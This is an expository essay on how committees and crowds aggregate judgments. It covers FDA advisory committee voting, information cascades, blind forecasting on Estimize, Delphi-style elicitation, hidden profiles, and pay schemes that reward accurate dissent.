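The FDA may also have become more willing to put warnings on new drugs. In Chan and Markou's sample, 39% of approved drugs had a boxed warning from the start when committees voted in turn, and 53% did when they voted at the same time. This could be because committees gave better advice or because the agency became more cautious.

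The FDA had good reason to be more cautious. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the agency of missing the danger. In February 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market, and *The New York Times* found that ten of its members had financial ties to drug companies. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) reports that Congress and the Institute of Medicine pushed for reform. While the FDA was changing the voting rule, it also made it harder for experts with conflicts of interest to serve, and Congress was drafting a new law on the agency's powers and funding.

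Chan and Markou tried to rule out such explanations, and their findings held up. They adjusted for members' financial conflicts and for the mix of people on each committee. They also compared meetings with the same chair, looked separately at committees where at least three-quarters of the members had served under both rules, and repeated the analysis using only the three years on either side of the change.

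These checks make it unlikely that a slow change in membership explains the broader discussions. They can't separate the effect of the voting rule from the effects of other changes in the same few months, and there is no control group because every committee switched together. The number of good drugs the committees wrongly rejected also can't be observed, since few of those drugs reach the market. There is therefore strong evidence that simultaneous voting reduced unanimity, but only suggestive evidence that it made drugs safer.

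### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has kept the voting rule, and it still listed its 2008 guidance as final in February 2026. However, the agency now relies less on its committees.

In 2024 the main debate was whether members of FDA advisory committees should keep voting at all. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had suggested that they might do better to discuss products without a vote. But in a survey of more than 400 current and former members, 95% wanted to keep voting on medical products, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

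In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, head of the FDA's drug centre, went further and said the agency "would like to get away" from having panels review and vote on individual drugs, KFF Health News reported in *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He later backed away from the remarks, according to *The FDA's emerging aversion to advisory committees* (Fattorini, 2025). But panel meetings had already become rare. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 38 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 up to 6 November.

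The FDA also overruled its committees more often in 2025. It went against three of their seven recommendations, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

The FDA scheduled a committee to review two cancer drugs on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap in committee meetings, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. Committees have continued to vote on individual products since then. In July, one committee voted 9 to 3 against a muscular dystrophy therapy and 10 to 3 for a melanoma drug, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*. Another committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader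 use of certain peptides*.

### When voting in turn does as well or better

Under the FDA's old rule, members voted in turn, and late voters heard earlier voters' reasons as well as their votes. A member who first mentioned a problem while voting could still change the minds of those after her. When everyone votes at once, a concern that nobody has raised beforehand can't influence other members' votes, so the FDA told chairs to ask every member for her views before the vote.

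Voting in turn may also do no harm if members care only about the committee's decision. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved a general version of this in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000). Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo vote in that order, decide by majority, and have equally precise signals. If Ada and Ben disagree, their votes cancel out, and Cleo does best to follow her own signal. If they agree, the decision is already made, so she still has no reason to vote against her signal.

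Dekel and Piccione showed that if honest voting is an equilibrium when such members vote simultaneously, meaning nobody gains by deviating from it, it is also an equilibrium when they vote in turn. This does not guarantee that they will vote honestly. If Ada and Ben agree, Cleo also loses nothing by copying them, so even a slight wish to be on the winning side would lead her to do so. FDA members have a stronger reason to copy, because they vote under their own names and the agency makes the final decision.

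Sequential voting can do better than simultaneous voting when one answer looks more likely from the start. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert reveals her signal only if it could change her mind about which answer is more likely. Suppose a drug has a 65% chance of deserving approval, and two experts, Cleo and Ben, each receive a signal about it. Cleo's signal is right 70% of the time and Ben's is right 60% of the time.

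If they vote simultaneously, only Cleo's vote reveals her signal. A signal for rejection would lower her belief in approval to 44%, so she would vote to reject. It would lower Ben's only to 55%, so he votes to approve whatever his signal is. The decision-maker learns nothing from his vote and follows Cleo's, which is right 70% of the time.

Now suppose Cleo votes first. If she votes to approve, the public belief rises to 81% and Ben will agree with her whatever his signal. That does no harm, since his signal could not have changed the decision. If she votes to reject, the public belief falls to 44%, close enough to 50% for Ben's signal to matter. If his signal favors approval, the belief rises to 54% and the decision-maker approves; if it favors rejection, the belief falls to 35% and the decision-maker rejects.

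| Procedure | Whose signals can affect the decision | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Nobody's | 65% |
| Simultaneous votes | Cleo's | 70% |
| Ben first, then Cleo | Cleo's | 70% |
| Cleo first, then Ben | Both | 71.9% |

When Cleo goes first, the decision-maker approves the drug unless both signals favour rejection. The decision-maker is right 88% of the time when the drug deserves approval, 42% of the time when it does not, and 71.9% of the time overall.

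The gain is small and depends on the initial chance of approval. With these two experts, it appears only if that chance is between about 61% and 70%, or between 30% and 39%. If the chance is closer to 50%, either Ben and Cleo both reveal their signals when they vote simultaneously, or Ben's signal could not affect the decision. If it is further from 50%, neither of them reveals anything under either procedure.

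This advantage would probably be rare on FDA committees. Newham and Midjord's estimated priors range from 44% to 84%, and the average member's signal is right about 80% of the time. Most members therefore have strong enough evidence to vote against the initial view without first hearing a colleague do so. The patient and consumer representatives, whose signals are less precise, may be exceptions.

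Laboratory experiments also suggest that the best procedure depends on what people want. In one version of Hung and Plott's cascade experiment, participants voted in turn and earned money if the majority was right. They followed their own signals more often than people who earned money for their own guesses, which is consistent with Dekel and Piccione's argument. When Hung and Plott instead rewarded participants for agreeing with the majority, they copied each other more.

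Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey compared the two procedures in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* (2007). Participants had to pay a fee to vote. Voting in turn made better use of their information, and in some conditions it was more efficient overall, because later voters could abstain and save the fee once earlier votes had made the answer clear. But early voters paid more than their share. FDA members are already in the room and only have to press a button, so this result applies better to reviewers who would each have to spend days on a file before voting.

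## What is gained by collecting judgments before people talk?

Members of FDA committees vote simultaneously, but only after hours of hearing each other's opinions. If a chair collects written judgments before the discussion, members have not yet had the chance to copy each other. The largest field experiment on this comes from a website where people forecast company earnings.

### The Estimize experiments

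On Estimize, anyone can forecast how much a company will earn per share in the coming quarter. About a third of users are financial professionals, and the rest include students and people who work in other industries. The site publishes the average forecast, which it calls the consensus. Until late 2015, users saw the consensus and every individual forecast on a company's page before entering their own, much like people joining the line in the cascade model.

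Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's logs to see who had looked at that page before forecasting. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, they compared the average forecast of users who had looked with the average forecast of users who had not. The average from users who had not looked was more accurate 59% of the time.

Users chose whether to look at other forecasts, and perhaps those who looked knew less to begin with. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in mid-2015. They randomly selected stocks, then randomly assigned some visitors to those stocks' pages to be "blind". Blind users could not see the Estimize consensus or anyone else's forecast, but they could still see the company's past earnings and the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could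 see everything, and dropped pairs made more than 24 hours apart.

The blind average was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which looks too low. A simple sign test gives about 0.02, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

In the pilot, which covered 13 of these stocks, blind users saw the hidden forecasts as soon as they had submitted their own and could then revise. The average of their first forecasts was more accurate than the average of their revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But the ten gains were small, adding up to about 3.2 cents a share, and the two losses, mostly on the drug company Gilead, added up to the same amount. Hiding other people's forecasts therefore usually helped in the pilot, but it did not reduce the average error.

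Because of these results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide everyone's forecasts from each user until she had made her own. Da and Huang found that, for the same 1,641 stocks, the Estimize consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time after the change. *Following the crowd*, a University of Notre Dame press release (Roddel, 2019), gives both figures without mentioning that they come from different years. Other improvements to the site in the meantime could have contributed to the gain. More forecasts per stock do not explain it, because the consensus also improved among stocks with ten forecasts or fewer. The randomised comparison supports the same conclusion and is better evidence.

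### Why better forecasts can make a worse average

Users who could see other people's forecasts made slightly better forecasts themselves. In the experiment, their errors were about a quarter of a cent smaller. Yet the average of their forecasts was worse, which is possible because of a simple identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

A group's average forecast is accurate if its members are accurate, or if they err in different directions and their errors cancel. Copying makes the members more accurate but also less diverse, where diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. If diversity falls by more than the individual errors do, the average forecast gets worse.

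Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share, and four people forecast that figure in turn. Ada goes first and reports her private estimate. Each later forecaster reports the midpoint between their own private estimate and the average of the forecasts so far.

| Forecaster | Private estimate | Published forecast | Weight of the private estimate in the published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 90 | 54.7% |
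| Ben | 104 | 97 | 18.2% |
| Cleo | 98 | 95.8 | 14.6% |
| Dev | 112 | 103.1 | 12.5% |
| Average | 101 | 96.5 | |

The individuals' average squared error falls from 66 to 34, so the typical forecast improves. But diversity falls further, from 65 to 22, and the error of the average grows from 1 cent to 3.5 cents. Ada's low estimate pulled down every later estimate, so it makes up more than half of the final average.

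Copying would have done no harm if Cleo had gone first, since her private estimate was the closest, but nobody knows in advance whose estimate will be closest. If all four people are equally accurate and make independent errors, weighting their estimates this unequally makes the average only as reliable as an equally weighted average of 2.7 people's estimates.

The Estimize data show the same trade-off. Forecasts by users who had looked at the page were individually more accurate for 54% of announcements but more diverse for only 41%. Users also followed forecasters whose pages many others had viewed, even though these forecasters were no more accurate than the rest. But users protected the consensus by giving their own information more weight than they should have, as the average player did in the cascade experiments.

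In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) had nearly 2,000 people online answer questions from a set of 1,000, on subjects ranging from the age of buildings to the emotions on people's faces. Some saw the crowd's answer so far, some saw the three latest answers, some saw three answers from the most confident people, and some saw no other answers. Only the people who saw the crowd's answer did worse as a crowd than those who saw no other answers. This may be because a running consensus pulls everyone the same way, while three individual answers often disagree.

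### When seeing other people's estimates helps

Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about whether people should see each other's estimates at all. In both, everyone first answered alone.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

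When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not change significantly. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, or outside it, so an official who took the narrow range as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

The collective error in this experiment if anything fell slightly, although Simoiu and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that groups converged on worse answers. Since diversity fell and the collective error did not rise, the identity above implies that the students' individual answers became more accurate on average.

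In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that groups could improve their estimates. They recruited groups of 40 people online and controlled who saw whose answers. In the equal network, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the star network, one person was connected to everybody else, and the other 39 saw only her answer. People estimated things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, then revised their estimates twice.

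In the equal network, the group's average became more accurate in 12 of 13 trials. Its error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of people's first answers. Control groups, whose members revised without seeing anyone else's answers, did not improve significantly. The equal network's average improved because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more, which gave accurate people more influence on the average. This pattern remained after Becker and colleagues controlled for how far each person's answer was from her neighbours' answers.

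In the star network, whether the group's error fell or rose depended on the person in the middle. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when her answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. It would have been hard to choose a good person for the position, because someone's accuracy on one question barely predicted her accuracy on the next (the correlation was below 0.05).

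*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) concludes that the key property of a network is its centralisation, meaning how unequally it distributes influence. That fits Estimize, where early and popular forecasters had more influence than others. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that equal influence is not always best and that the distribution of people's first estimates also matters.

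On some questions, a few people guess far too high and distort the simple average. When Lorenz and colleagues asked for Switzerland's population density, the average first answer was 2,644 people per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. In such cases, giving one randomly chosen person extra influence tends to help, because that person is unlikely to be one of the few who guessed far too high. When the first estimates contain few extreme values, equal influence works better.

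This also helps explain why Lorenz and colleagues found so little improvement. They measured each group's answer by the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large numbers. For population density, the geometric mean was 132, so using it had already removed most of the error that influence might have corrected. Their groups were also smaller, which would have made an improvement as modest as the one in the equal network harder to detect.

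In both experiments, the first feedback summarised answers from people who had not yet influenced each other. On the old Estimize site, by contrast, users saw the consensus before giving their own estimates, and it already reflected earlier copying. People can therefore gain from seeing each other's answers if everyone records their own first. Keeping those first answers is also useful, because the spread of the revised ones understates how uncertain the group is.

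### From the first estimate to the final answer

The Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol all start by having people separately write down what they think, but they differ in the steps that follow.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert privately sends an estimate to a coordinator, who returns a summary of the group's answers without names. The experts then reconsider and submit new estimates, and the cycle repeats without them ever talking to each other directly.

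In the classic version, the rounds continue until the experts reach a consensus, but there is no agreed definition of consensus. Researchers have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement, according to *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024). The European Food Safety Authority avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the final answers. In one study that used its version, three melanoma specialists estimated how many patients with advanced melanoma would develop certain secondary tumours. After seeing each other's anonymous estimates and reasons, they revised their own estimates once, and the researchers averaged the results.

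Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced the nominal group technique in 1971 for people who meet in person. Members first write down their ideas in silence. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one at a time from each person and writing it where everyone can see it, until nobody has any ideas left. The group discusses each idea in turn, mainly to make sure everyone understands it. Finally, each member ranks or scores the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the results. The technique suits open questions, such as which hazards a review should examine, better than numerical ones.

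In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate, usually with a lower and an upper bound. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names and leads a discussion of why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. The experts do not have to agree. An analyst combines the second estimates and can weight them equally or give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Soares and colleagues describe a team that used the protocol to plan a clinical trial for bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Experts met online to estimate how likely patients were to need hospital admission under each of two treatments, and the team averaged their second estimates with equal weights.

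| | Delphi method | Nominal group technique | IDEA protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people first write alone | An estimate, sometimes with reasons | A list of ideas | An estimate with bounds |
| What they see next | An anonymous summary | Everyone's ideas, one at a time | Everyone's estimates, without names |
| Whether they talk | No | Yes, about each idea in turn | Yes, about why the estimates differ |
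| How they finish | More private estimates | A private ranking or score | A second private estimate |
| How the group's answer emerges | By agreement or averaging | By adding up the scores | By averaging |

All three procedures collect the final judgments privately as well as the first ones. In another common procedure, the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), experts begin with private estimates but agree on one answer together after the discussion, by asking how a rational and impartial observer would sum up their views. The private estimates ensure that the group sees its initial disagreements, but a forceful member can still sway the final answer.

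### Do these procedures make answers more accurate?

Researchers have tested the Delphi method far more than the other two, with mixed results. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate individuals in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with groups that held an ordinary discussion, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts don't measure how large the differences were, and many of the studies used students answering general-knowledge questions.

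An earlier, more critical review, Fred Woudenberg's *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991), found no clear evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. Delphi was very good at producing consensus, but Woudenberg attributed this largely to pressure to conform. Anonymity does not remove that pressure entirely, because an expert who sees that she is far from the group's median may move towards it without learning anything about the question.

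Repeated feedback can be harmful when a question has a tempting wrong answer. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016), 52 students answered five questions ten times each, seeing the distribution of other students' answers between rounds. A correct answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one earned nothing, and "I am not sure" earned 6. Students could therefore expect to earn more tokens from a definite answer than from "I am not sure" only if they were more than 60% sure of it.

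Students who first said they were unsure learned the most. About half of them were right by the last round, compared with about a quarter of those who started with a definite wrong answer. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on how many students were confidently wrong at the start. Confident wrong answers were most common on a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. One wrong answer to it seems obviously right to most people.

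According to Simoiu and colleagues, Asher Koriat found in 2015 that group discussion made answers more accurate when individuals did better than chance and less accurate when they did worse. Chance is also the threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem.

The improvement in the equal network depended on inaccurate people being readier to change their minds, so it could fail on a tricky question. There, the people who are wrong are confident and keep their answers, while those who doubt themselves move towards them. A coordinator cannot detect this from the first round of answers, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

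There is less evidence about the other procedures. In a 1974 comparison by Van de Ven and Delbecq, nominal groups and Delphi groups both produced more ideas than ordinary discussion groups. The researchers measured the number of ideas and the members' satisfaction, not whether the groups reached the right answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) wrote that they knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA reliably with SHELF or with Cooke's method, which weights experts by their scores on test questions and needs no discussion. They also noted that researchers had hardly tested some standard advice, such as asking for bounds to improve people's best estimates.

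The case for collecting private judgments first is therefore stronger than the case for any particular way of revising them. On many questions, averaging the first answers may provide most of the benefit, so a group that adds further rounds should check whether they help on the kind of question it faces.

### Why discuss the question at all?

Even if averaging private answers works well, a group may still need to meet. People may each hold a different piece of the evidence, and an average of their conclusions can miss what the pieces imply together.

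Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are reviewing a drug that starts with even odds of deserving approval. Five independent findings each double or halve those odds. All three reviewers know the two findings in the drug's favour. The other three findings are against it, and each reviewer knows a different one.

| Who judges | Findings for | Findings against | Probability that the drug deserves approval |
|---|---|---|---|
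| Ada alone | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Ben alone | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Cleo alone | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Someone who knows all five findings | 2 | 3 | 33% |

If the three reviewers vote simultaneously, they approve the drug unanimously. The average of their private estimates is 67%, although all the evidence together supports only 33%. A Delphi round that reports numbers without reasons would not help, because each reviewer would see that her two colleagues' estimates match hers exactly. They can discover the mistake only by telling each other what they know.

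In a hidden profile, a group has the information it needs to identify the best option, but each member has only part of it. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment on hidden profiles in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each student saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups did, even though the members had all the information between them and were free to discuss it.

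A group is more likely to hear a fact that everyone knows than one that only one member knows, because more people can mention it. If each of three people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, the group has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of hearing a fact that all three know and a 40% chance of hearing one that only one of them knows. People also tend to defend the view they arrived with. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which the facts needed to find the best answer are divided among the members. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

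Discussion is therefore necessary in these cases, but ordinary discussion usually fails. A chair can make it more likely to work by asking people to write down their evidence along with their estimates, and by going through every item. The nominal group technique does this with ideas, and the facilitator in the IDEA protocol can do it by asking for the reasons behind each estimate.

The order in which people share their preferences and evidence may also matter. In experiments that Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt published in 2010, people who learned early on which option their colleagues preferred paid less attention to the information that followed, and made worse decisions. This may be a weakness of the IDEA protocol, whose facilitator shows everyone's estimates before the discussion. A chair could instead collect the estimates, keep them sealed while members present their evidence,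 and reveal them afterwards.

### How shared evidence limits a panel

Experts often make the same mistakes even when they don't copy each other, because they have read the same studies and learned the same methods. Having them write down their answers separately doesn't prevent these mistakes.

Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is c. If the errors of a single judge have variance V, the sum of all n errors has variance nV + n(n − 1)cV. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

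V × [c + (1 − c)/n]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.3, the bracket equals 0.37, so averaging removes 63% of the variance. Three independent judges would remove 67%. The ten correlated judges are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones.

| Number of judges | Worth when c = 0.1 | Worth when c = 0.3 | Worth when c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
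| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Each entry is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. A panel of any size is at most as reliable as 1/c independent judges.

People's judgments can improve even as their errors become more correlated. If Ada, Ben and Cleo tell each other about all five findings, they will all say 33%, and their errors will be perfectly correlated. Averaging their answers adds nothing, but each answer is better because it draws on all the evidence. The formula measures the gain from averaging, given how good the members' judgments already are. Correlation does harm when it comes from copying, or from a shared mistake that nobody in the group can notice.

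Choosing different kinds of people usually helps more than choosing more of them. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten judges to a hundred raises the equivalent number of independent judges from only 2.7 to 3.3. Keeping ten judges but lowering the correlation to 0.1 raises it to 5.3. Hanea and colleagues report that, in simulations and experiments, the useful size of a panel is between five and twelve people, and they advise recruiting experts who differ in age, experience and field. They also caution against relying on reputation, since neither an expert's credentials nor her colleagues' recommendations predict how well she will judge uncertain facts.

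## What makes people voice a dissenting view that is right?

Someone who wrote down her view before a meeting still has to decide whether to defend it. If she gains only by being right herself, her best choice is to go along with the others, even though her dissent would help them.

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott tested whether different pay rules would change this. They ran the usual cascade experiment, with signals that were right two times in three, under three rules. Under the first, participants earned money if their own guess was right. Under the second, they earned money if the majority was right. Under the third, they earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right.

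When participants earned money for their own accuracy, cascades began in 78% of trials, according to *Chapter Three, Part V* (2010), an online copy of part of James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. Paying them for the majority's accuracy made cascades much rarer and the groups' answers more accurate. Cascades remained common when participants were paid to conform, a situation like that of a committee member whose reappointment depends on getting along with her colleagues.

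### Pay for the group's accuracy

*Information cascades revisited* (The Noisy Channel, 2012) uses an example to show why paying people for the majority's accuracy works. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli vote in turn on whether to approve a drug, and the majority decides. Each has a signal that is right with probability 2/3. Ada and Ben have voted to approve, but Cleo's signal favours rejection.

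If Cleo approves, she has a two-in-three chance of being right. Her vote also settles the matter, so the group has the same two-in-three chance. If she votes to reject, her own chance of being right falls to one in three, but Dev's and Eli's signals now count. The group will reject the drug if both of them also have signals for rejection, and approve it otherwise. That gives the right answer 8/9 of the time if the drug deserves approval and 4/9 of the time if it does not:

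2/3 × 8/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 20/27, or 74%

Someone who cares only about the group's accuracy therefore votes to reject, and someone who cares only about her own votes to approve.

Most organisations would mix individual and group pay, but adding a small team bonus to individual pay would change very little. Cleo gives up a third of her individual pay, on average, when she reveals her signal, and this raises the group's accuracy by only 2/27. She will therefore reveal it only if more than 9/11 of her pay, about 82%, depends on the group. With eleven voters who otherwise follow their own signals, the figure rises to 88%, because one vote is less likely to change the result.

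The Noisy Channel also considers paying everyone according to the accuracy of the last person in line. Everyone earlier in line then does best by reporting their own signal, and the last person can follow the majority of all the signals. But under any such scheme, members who share the reward equally have little reason to study the evidence carefully, since most of the benefit of their effort goes to other people.

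Some people help those who come after them even when it earns them nothing. In *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) ran cascade experiments with two parallel lines of participants, who all did the same task and earned a euro for a correct guess. Everyone could see the earlier guesses from one line, but nobody saw the guesses from the other. When following the crowd offered only a moderate advantage, participants whose guesses others would see went against their own signals significantly less often than those whose guesses stayed hidden. The two lines behaved alike when the advantage was large.

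In a second experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer showed participants after each round the signals behind the earlier guesses. The difference between the lines grew, perhaps because people could now see that others' guesses were informative. Part of the bias towards one's own signal in cascade experiments may therefore be generosity rather than error. Generosity does not explain all of it, because participants whose guesses stayed private still leaned slightly towards their own signals when they had least to lose.

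### How much dissent is worth having

Dissent can do harm, because the dissenter is usually wrong. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) worked out how people should behave to maximise everyone's payoffs over time, with later people's payoffs counting somewhat less. They found that people should lean against the popular choice. When approval is already popular, for example, someone whose total evidence only just favours it should reject. Rejections then become more common, but others can infer more from each approval about the evidence behind it.

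This result holds at every step if the strengths of people's signals follow a log-concave distribution. An earlier version of the work, Smith and Sørensen's *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (2005), found that under the same condition, people should lean more strongly against a choice as it becomes more popular.

But some herding is still worthwhile. In the worked example with signals of precision 2/3, two approvals make the odds 4 to 1. If Cleo then follows a signal for rejection, she has a 33% chance of being right, compared with 67% if she approves, and there is a 20% chance that the herd she might prevent would have been wrong. If the known signals for approval outnumber those for rejection by five, the odds are 32 to 1. Someone who then follows a contrary signal has a 6% chance of being right instead of 94%, and the herd has only a 3% chance of being wrong. As the evidence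 for approval grows, dissenters are more likely to be wrong and less likely to prevent a mistake. Smith and colleagues show that the range of beliefs at which people should copy others shrinks as the future matters more, but never disappears while the present matters at all.

Even people who care about everyone who decides after them sometimes settle on the wrong answer. Smith and Sørensen attribute this to having few actions to choose from, such as only yes or no, rather than to selfishness.

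Smith and colleagues also designed payments that would lead self-interested people to behave in the efficient way. The payments reward a person when the next person copies their choice. Because the next person has new evidence, her copying is some indication that the earlier choice was sound. The organiser can therefore pay people before the right answer is known.

A flat bonus for being copied, however, would strengthen the herd. After two approvals, Cleo can be certain that Dev will copy her if she also approves. If she rejects, he will copy her only if his own signal favours rejection, which she would expect 44% of the time. In the scheme that Smith and colleagues propose, the payment also depends on the public belief and on which action the person took. Its designer would have to know how precise people's signals are and track the public belief, which is harder in a committee than in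 a model.

### When a bonus for disagreement backfires

A simpler scheme pays people for choosing the unpopular option, right or wrong. Suppose Cleo earns $100 for a correct vote and a bonus for voting to reject after Ada and Ben have approved. If her signal favours rejection, she expects $67 from approving and $33 plus the bonus from rejecting, so she will reject if the bonus is above $33. If her signal favours approval, she expects $89 from approving and $11 plus the bonus from rejecting.

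Any bonus between $33 and $78 therefore makes her vote reveal her signal. If the bonus is below $33, she approves regardless of her signal, and if it is above $78, she rejects regardless of it, so in both cases the others learn nothing from her vote. The useful range rises and narrows as support for the herd's choice grows. At odds of 32 to 1, the bonus has to be between $88 and $97.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, examined whether an organiser could afford such bonuses. In their model, signals can be arbitrarily strong, but very strong ones are rare. Someone with overwhelming evidence eventually ends any wrong herd, but this can take so long that the expected number of mistakes is infinite. Brandl and colleagues proved that when strong signals are this rare, no organiser with a finite budget can make that number finite. Choosing which earlier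 actions each person sees does not help, because people with better information about the past rely less on their own signals.

The budget here counts every bonus the organiser offers, including those that nobody claims, but she can make the actual payments as small as she likes. She offers a bonus only when the public belief strongly favours one option, and sets it so that only people with strong contrary evidence want it. Such people are rare, so she seldom pays, but she has to keep making large offers indefinitely. A real committee can likewise offer a large reward for dissent at little cost, as long as it isn't large enough to tempt people who have nothing to report.

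Bonuses for dissent can also affect how much evidence people gather. In Ivanik and Lukyanov's *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2026), each person decides whether to pay for a signal before choosing between two actions. She earns 1 for being right, plus a bonus that is larger the fewer people have chosen her action so far. Without a bonus, people soon stop buying signals because a signal could no longer change their choice. The bonus can make someone undecided again, which is when a signal is worth most.

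The table shows their example, in which a signal has precision 2/3 and costs 0.05. The first column gives the bonus for an action that nobody has taken yet, as a share of the reward for being right.

| Largest bonus | Average number of signals bought | Chance that the final public belief favours the wrong answer | Share of correct choices in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.11 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
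| 0.12 to 0.45 | 3.6 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.46 to 0.73 | 7 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.74 to 0.88 | 10.6 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 6% | 89% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 6% | 69% |

A larger bonus leads to more research and better decisions, up to about 0.88. Above that, it produces no more research, and some people choose an option they believe is wrong because it pays better. An observer who tracked the public belief would still be right 94% of the time, but anyone who relied on a typical person's choice would do worse.

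The bonus can also fail if it depends too heavily on the latest choices. Ivanik and Lukyanov give an example with a different kind of signal, in which each new action counts for four-fifths of an option's measured popularity. The first person acquires a weak signal and acts on it. Everyone after her acquires no signal and does the opposite of the person before. Half of their choices are wrong, and the public belief stays at about 52% permanently. A chair who praised each speaker for disagreeing with the last one could similarly get a lot of argument but no new evidence.

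### Paying people to improve on the consensus

To reward accurate dissent, an organiser has to compare what people said with what happened. A proper scoring rule does this in such a way that people expect the highest score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known one is the quadratic or Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome. If she believes the probability is q and reports r, her expected penalty is

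q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when r equals q. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost her.

A scoring rule alone does not reward people for adding information, because someone who repeats an accurate consensus scores as well as the people who produced it. An organiser can fix this by paying each person according to how much lower her penalty is than the consensus's.

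Suppose a committee puts the chance that a drug will cause liver damage at 10%, Dev says 40%, and each forecast is penalized by its squared error. If the damage occurs, the committee's penalty is 0.81 and Dev's is 0.36, so he gains 0.45 relative to the committee. If it does not, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.16, so he loses 0.15. On average, he gains only if the true chance is above 25%, halfway between the two forecasts. If he believes the chance is 40%, he can expect to gain 0.09 by saying so, but nothing by saying 70% to get attention.

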